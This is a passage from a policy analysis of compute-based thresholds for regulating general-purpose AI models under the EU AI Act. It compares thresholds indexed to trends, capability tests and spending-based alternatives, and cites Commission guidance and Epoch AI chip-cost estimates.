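A legislature could tie the threshold to a trend, but the result depends on what the legislature wants to keep constant. The table starts from 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023.

| What stays constant | Yearly change in the threshold | Threshold in October 2026, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest training runs | Rises 5-fold | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip cost of a run at the threshold | Rises 1.49-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ |
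| Capability of a model at the threshold | Falls 3-fold | 5 × 10²³ |

The last row assumes that training methods improve threefold a year, the rate at which MIT researchers estimate that better algorithms are lowering the price of AI. At that level, the threshold would cover nearly every model of any commercial importance.

The AI Act's wording supports the first approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues also recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. A threshold of 9 × 10²⁶ would probably cover fewer models than that, so regulators would have to set it lower and adjust it as new models appear.

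The main objection is that a rising threshold releases models from regulation while their capabilities stay the same. A model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Supporters can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, and that regulators and developers will have had time to prepare before smaller models catch up. That reply is weaker for dangers that nobody has learned to control.

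The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Frequent changes would make planning harder for developers, since a training run takes months and the threshold could change before it ends.

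### Adding other tests or replacing compute

Regulators can keep compute as a first filter and then use other evidence to decide which models need attention. The AI Act already allows this by letting the European Commission designate models and letting providers contest a classification, and the Commission says it may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. A second test would help regulators classify efficient models below the threshold and narrow models above it. For example, the Commission says a speech-transcription system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the lower threshold but isn't general-purpose because it can do only one task.

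Relying on capability tests alone would avoid the problem that an operation's value changes over time. However, developers can run the full tests only once a model exists, while some duties, such as protecting its weights from theft, need to apply during training. Compute gives an earlier warning, even if it is less accurate. Test results also depend on how much computing power a model may use to answer, and a developer might design a model to score poorly on the regulator's tests.

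A threshold based on spending would continue to exempt small developers as chips get cheaper, without needing repeated updates. But the same training run costs different companies different amounts, partly because Google does not pay NVIDIA's profit margin on its own chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on a GB300. Unless a regulator set standard prices for each chip, Google could train a much larger model than its competitors before reaching the threshold.
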